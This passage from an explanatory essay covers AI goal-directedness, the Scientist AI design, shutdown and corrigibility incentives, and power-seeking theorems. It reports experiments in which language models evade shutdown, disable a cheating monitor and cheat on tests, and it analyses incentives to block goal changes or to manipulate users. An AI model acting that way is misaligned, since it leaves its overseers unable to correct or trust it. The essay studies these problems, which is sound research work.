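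**Prediction.** A network called the Predictor estimates how likely a statement is, given the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might account for the evidence. One of its suggestions must always be that what the person said is true. Suppose the bridge is open a quarter of the time, and the driver would send the message 80% of the time if it were open and 10% of the time if it were closed, perhaps to excuse a detour. By Bayes' rule,

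$$P(\text{open}\mid\text{message})=\frac{0.25\times0.8}{0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.1}\approx0.73$$

The message raises the probability to 73%, but the system doesn't simply accept the message as true or learn to send such messages itself. For harder questions, the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor evaluates each one.

**Release.** Before anyone sees an answer, a *guardrail* asks the Predictor how much releasing it would raise the chance of some specified harm. It measures the change in log-odds:

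$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% scores about 0.70, so the system would withhold it if the limit were 0.5. The same guardrail could check the actions of other AI agents.

The most important rule is that developers must train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never let what happens after it gives an answer affect its score. They also can't choose between two versions by seeing which does better in use. They may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as further evidence. The Predictor can learn that a certain forecast would cause a bank run, but it never gets a reward for causing or preventing one.

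Another difficulty is that some predictions can make themselves true. If the system says that a bank run is very likely, customers may panic and cause one, but if it says that a run is unlikely, they may stay calm and prevent one. Either answer would be accurate, so something has to choose between them, and a hidden goal could influence the choice. In the current design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible answer, and ordinary code picks one by a rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the safer answer. The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

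### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors we would find in any group if we grouped untrained Predictors by score. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

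The proof is simple, and the result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them. If a random Predictor had a 1% chance of making each mistake independently, the chance that it would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

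Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a hidden goal would make the mistakes depend on each other, because a single planner inside the network that aimed for the harm could cause all 10,000. They answer that such a planner would make the Predictor less accurate, and that nothing in training would favour it. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than reinforcement learning would produce, but it doesn't show how many there would be. They acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R in practice, and that the network might have beliefs it can't express as statements, which the Explainer would never reveal.

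Scientist AI is more developed as a theory than as a working system. In June 2025, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. But the July 2026 paper describes what the first stage must achieve without giving an algorithm for it, and leaves testing to future work. So Scientist AI is not yet evidence that a system without goals can match current agents.

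### Choosing what to investigate

Scientists explain the data they get, but they also choose which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue, and both choices look goal-directed. If inquiry requires such choices, a system that never makes them might be a poor scientist.

Under the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, a system can rank experiments by how much they would teach us, and people can run them. Suppose traffic and slow loading are equally likely explanations for late deliveries. A trial delivery on a quiet Sunday would have a 90% chance of arriving on time if traffic is to blame and a 10% chance if loading is. Before the trial, our uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Whichever result we get, one explanation will then have a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Repainting the van would teach us nothing, because both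 explanations predict the same result. Scientist AI would suggest informative experiments more often than uninformative ones, and a guardrail would reject dangerous ones.

The 2026 paper extends this answer to searching databases and running programs. Ordinary code that people can inspect would decide when to search or run a program, while the Predictor would only estimate probabilities. If a learned component chose which tool to use, developers would score it on whether its choice made the answer more accurate, not on the choice's effects in the world. The Explainer's choice of what to think about would have a similar aim.

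Bengio therefore moves the choices to other parts of the system and limits what they can aim at. This doesn't show that inquiry can do without goals, since finding something out is still a goal, and it can be a risky one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that developers must stop the system from planning to tamper with the source of its information. A full research agent would also need to do more than pick one good experiment at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such agents for later.

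### Why people build goal-directed systems anyway

Shah thinks intelligence doesn't entail goals, but still expects people to build goal-directed systems because they are useful. People want help with their goals, and if an AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user will do better by leaving most decisions to it. An AI that searches for ways to reach a goal can also find ones that no person would have thought of. In Shah's example, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with the 37th move of a game it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

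These reasons don't favour a fixed goal. Shah describes an assistant whose user decides each morning what it should do, and which plans only for that day. It could prove the theorem on Monday and plan the route on Tuesday. Customers want a system that does what they ask, and one that kept working on Monday's theorem when asked to plan Tuesday's route would be a bad product. Shah doesn't think such an assistant would necessarily be safe, since a powerful system could do a lot of harm in a day.

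Competition could still lead people to build systems they later regret. A trading firm might want an AI that maximises profit without supervision, and if the AI broke the law without getting caught, other investors would bear the cost. According to the goal-agnostic account, most systems with badly chosen goals fail in obvious ways first, so firms would have a chance to learn, but this is not guaranteed.

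Developers have mostly built what Shah expected. The leading systems of 2026 learn to predict text and are then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for completing tasks. This is strong evidence about developers' incentives, and it suggests that rewarding results works well for getting models to finish long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that capability requires goals, because much of these models' general ability comes from predicting text and nobody has yet trained a system like Scientist AI on a comparable scale.

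If someone built such a Predictor and it couldn't do original research, that would be some evidence that research requires goals. If it succeeded, we would have to check which part of the system did the research. A Predictor that only judged other people's ideas would be a weaker counterexample than one that solved problems nobody else could. If it succeeded only after its developers added a program that set goals and pursued them for months, the whole system would have goals even if the Predictor didn't.

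## Changing the goal of a system that is already pursuing one

A developer who adds a goal-pursuing program to a predictor may want to change the goal halfway through a job. The A* program was retargetable because it would accept either D1 or A3 as its destination before it started. But a system can accept any goal at the start and still resist when someone tries to replace that goal later. We can also change A*'s goal later, by stopping the program, typing in a new square and running it again. The program never resists because its map contains only squares, so none of its plans could involve the person at the keyboard.

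A more capable planner might include that person in its plans. Suppose an assistant's goal is to prove as many lemmas as possible by Friday. It will prove 100 if nobody interferes. There is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it to planning routes on Monday evening, when it will have proved only 20. It could block the owner's messages, but that would take as long as proving 5 lemmas.

- If it leaves the messages alone, it can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 lemmas.
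- If it blocks them, it can expect 100 − 5 = 95.

A route-planning system blocks attempts to change its goal, even though it would still plan routes well after the change. It judges the change by its current goal, which is less likely to be achieved if the system stops pursuing it. Omohundro and Bostrom both concluded that keeping its goal is useful to a system with almost any goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that a system has this reason to resist change even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

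A threat can give a system a reason to change its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a more powerful AI captures one whose goal is to make paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captive obeys because it expects that refusing would lead to fewer paperclips.

### Paying a system to accept the change

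Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would remove the reason to resist. They studied a shutdown button, which raises the same problem as a change of goal. One approach is to compensate the system. Suppose each lemma is worth one point and the assistant gets a bonus if its owner switches it. Suppose also that it could guarantee the switch by provoking the owner, but would again lose 5 lemmas by doing so.

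| Bonus for being switched | Leave the owner alone | Block the messages | Provoke a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | **95** | 65 |
| 80 | **100** | 95 | 95 |
| 120 | 120 | 95 | **135** |

The assistant blocks the switch if the bonus is too small and provokes it if the bonus is too large. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. In this example, any bonus between 70 and 90 works, but if blocking and provoking each mean giving up only one lemma, the range shrinks to between 78 and 82. A system that wanted to be shut down might even do something harmful to alarm its owners into shutting it down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) nevertheless recommends building such a system, and argues that this danger is less serious than it looks.

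The right bonus also changes as the assistant works. If it found a method that would let it prove 180 lemmas by Friday, a bonus of 80 would no longer be enough. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people stop it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the bonus adjusts so that the system always expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button.

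This removes the incentive to spend resources on blocking or provoking a shutdown, but it creates other incentives. Suppose a system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10 points, and the bonus would make a press also worth 10. The system therefore builds the arm because it expects 10 points if it does, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

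Such a system also acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up anything, however small, to keep the button working. If it wrote software for construction machines, it would make no effort to ensure that they obeyed a shutdown command. It may not help for programmers to add the command themselves. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that a program that is still searching for ways to make paperclips, and can edit its own code, has a reason to delete any shutdown routine its programmers added.

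### Later designs

Soares and colleagues left the problem open. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a solution that works for nearly any goal. The method would first give the assistant a way to refuse the switch without penalty, so blocking messages would only waste time. It would then score each choice as if the assistant had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. Continuing the lemmas and accepting any switch would score slightly more than 100, while blocking the messages would score slightly more than 95 at best. The assistant receives this score when it makes the choice and doesn't weigh later scores, so it has no future reward to protect.

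Hudson proves that this doesn't reduce performance until someone requests a change. In one experiment, three language models had programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when their instructions told them to pass the tests and said they could disable it, but only 1% of the time when the instructions described Hudson's version of the goal. They still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, so accepting correction didn't make them behave well otherwise. The experiment changed only the prompt, and we don't yet know whether training would reliably give a model such a goal.

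A different design uses Thornley's idea that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being exactly indifferent. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they wouldn't give anything up to avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that such training can make agents much less useful. Even if an agent could collect far more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, it would choose between the two lengths at random.

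Together these results show that a running system doesn't have to resist a new goal. They also show that a system able to pursue any goal won't necessarily accept a change of goal, so a designer has to separately ensure that it accepts one.

### Is obedience a fixed goal?

Suppose an assistant always follows its current instruction. We could say that its goal changes with each new instruction, or that it has one fixed goal, to obey. These two descriptions can apply to systems that behave differently towards instructions they haven't received yet.

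A system that values obeying for its own sake has a reason to influence what people ask for. If it expects to find 90% of the short routes and 40% of the hard proofs it is asked for, and gets a point for each success, it gains half a point on average by persuading its user to ask for a route instead of a proof. More generally, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system that maximises its total reward over time has an incentive to change its users in ways that make later rewards easier to get, though it may not act on that incentive.

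*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for these incentives. A system has an incentive to control something, such as a user's opinions, if being able to influence it without affecting anything else would change how well the system can do. A program that chooses posts to maximise clicks has an incentive to control users' opinions, since it gains by making users easier to please. If its designers instead rewarded it for the clicks they would predict from the users' original opinions, it would gain nothing by changing those opinions.

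A system may not need to value obedience for someone to overwrite its goal. Whether it resists depends on whether it takes the overwriting into account. Arbital describes a similar difference between two standard learning methods when people sometimes interrupt the learner. Q-learning values each situation as if the learner will always take the best action next, so interruptions don't teach it to avoid situations where they happen. SARSA uses the action actually taken next, so it may learn to avoid those situations.

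We could tell such systems apart by letting each one edit the file it will read Tuesday's instruction from, while Monday's proof is still unfinished.

| What the system pursues | What it would do with the file |
|---|---|
| The proof, for as long as it takes | Write "keep working on the proof", or lock the file |
| Obeying as many instructions as possible | Write a very easy instruction |
| The current instruction, with no plans about later ones | Leave the file alone |

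Without access to the file, all three systems would work on the proof on Monday, and the second and third would both start on the route on Tuesday. GPT-5.1 changed its behavior at once when researchers rewrote its instructions, but a system of the second or third kind would have done the same. The test would also have to convince the system that nobody was watching, because a system that wanted to please its owner might leave the file alone for fear of getting caught.

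The second system has a fixed goal in the sense of claim C. We could also say the third has one, but that "fixed goal" would only describe how the system responds to instructions. It would give the system no reason to protect itself or steer its user, which are the behaviors that make people worry about fixed goals.

A system's preferences can also depend on whether it has received a command. Thorstad describes walking a dog that picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing until it hears the command, and then prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks an AI that cares about people's wishes could respond to a shutdown request in the same way, especially since the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. This explains obedience after the command better than behaviour before it, because a dog with these preferences might learn to eat where it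 can't hear its owner.

Experiments on current models fit this picture fairly well. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models worked through a list of math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. The high initial rates could simply mean that the models were finishing the job they had been given. The later drops suggest that models usually follow a clear request even when it stops them from finishing, but the job in this study was only a list of problems.

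### Most goals favour staying on

A system without a fixed goal could still be dangerous if most of the goals people might give it called for the same risky steps. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem about this. Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down or stay on and do one of three things: finish a proof, plan a route or translate a contract. If each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, there is a three in four chance that the goal favours staying on.

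We can check this by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Each assignment that favours shutdown gives three that favour staying on, because we can swap shutdown's value with that of any other outcome.

The theorem generalises this. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and consider every rearrangement of a given setting. If each setting that leads the system to choose A can be turned into *n* settings that lead it to choose B, with no setting counted twice, then

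$$\#\{\text{settings that lead to } B\}\ \ge\ n\times\#\{\text{settings that lead to } A\}$$

In the example, A is shutdown, B is the other three outcomes, and *n* is 3. The theorem doesn't require the system to choose perfectly, or even to maximise anything. It wouldn't apply to a system that always chose A, because no setting could redirect that system.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to training, using the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. An early learning method called DQN never left the game's first room, so no choice of reward could retarget it to a goal outside that room. Better methods explore further and can learn more goals. Turner and Tadepalli, who use "seeking power" to mean keeping options open, therefore speculate that trained systems will seek power more often as training methods improve. If so, the flexibility described by claim B is a source of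 risk. That flexibility concerns which goal someone sets at the start, and the theorem doesn't require the system to accept a new goal later.

### What the count leaves out

The theorem counts settings but doesn't give their probabilities. To turn the count into a probability of three in four, we have to assume that every rearrangement is equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends such an assumption as a way to represent complete ignorance about a system's goals, but also shows that we often can't tell which of two options gives a system more power without knowing something about those goals. The prediction is more useful when one option would give the system nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

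Developers know something about which goals an AI will have, because they choose its training. Suppose training gives an AI an 80% chance of ranking shutdown best when its owner asks for it. The number of settings on each side is the same as before, but only one AI in five would now prefer to stay on. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that what is useful for the goals future systems will have matters more than what is useful for goals on average.

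*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates the problem by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a place with nine harmless outcomes, such as counting sheep in nine different ways. The paper is aimed at an earlier theorem by Turner and others, but the objection also applies here. With nine outcomes in Dreamland and three elsewhere, three settings in four favour Dreamland. If the count were a good guide to behaviour, we could make AI safer just by adding more harmless outcomes to Dreamland. A sensible system would treat the nine outcomes as much the same, but then we can't learn much about its attitude to shutdown by counting outcomes either.

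Thorstad also compares an AI to someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. We could swap the values this person gives to the two outcomes, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly escaped becoming a robber. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still supports the weaker conclusion that if developers had no influence over an AI's goal, they should not expect a goal that favours shutdown.

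### Shifting goals and useful means

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that people who predict power-seeking usually imagine an agent with one overriding goal. One reader who replied to nostalgebraist thought this made little difference, because a mind with shifting goals will still pursue most of the same means. An assistant that wants a proof on Monday and a route on Tuesday can use more computing time on both days, so it could end up with a great deal of computing time without having one overriding goal.

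This seems right for means that pay off quickly. But an assistant whose goal will lapse on Monday evening has no reason to build a data centre that opens on Friday, unless it also cares about its later goals. A mind with shifting goals also lacks one of the usual aims, since it hasn't kept its goal the same. So shifting goals should make an assistant less likely to accumulate resources over the long term, but they don't prevent it from taking whatever it can get quickly.

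Thorstad disputes the next step, that agents will seek power because it is useful. Bostrom starts from the claim that some things, such as resources, would help with many goals. It doesn't follow that agents will pursue those things, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals may likewise have some that count against taking power.

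As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the objection, but what a model says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. During its security test, Claude Mythos 5 looked for a phone number and money, useful means that nobody had assigned to it. But it sought only what the test seemed to need, which is far from seeking control over humanity. Thorstad is right that the larger claim needs its own argument, which must account for what else the system cares about and how much.

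The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a conclusion between the two. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but the bias does not guarantee that they would do either.

### Whoever supplies the goal

A system that accepts every new goal would be easy to correct, but also easy to misuse. A burglar with the password could ask a route planner which streets will be empty on Tuesday night, and it would answer just as it would for its owner. Hudson acknowledges that someone could exploit this openness to switch an AI from a goal that benefits society to one that serves a few people. He therefore wants rules about which channels can change a goal, who may use them and what changes they may make.

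A system can in principle accept some changes and resist others. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) used simulations to study an agent designed to let people press its stop button. The agent still had a reason to protect its reward function from changes made in other ways. This protection would help against a burglar who tampered with the planner's code, but not against one who had the owner's password.
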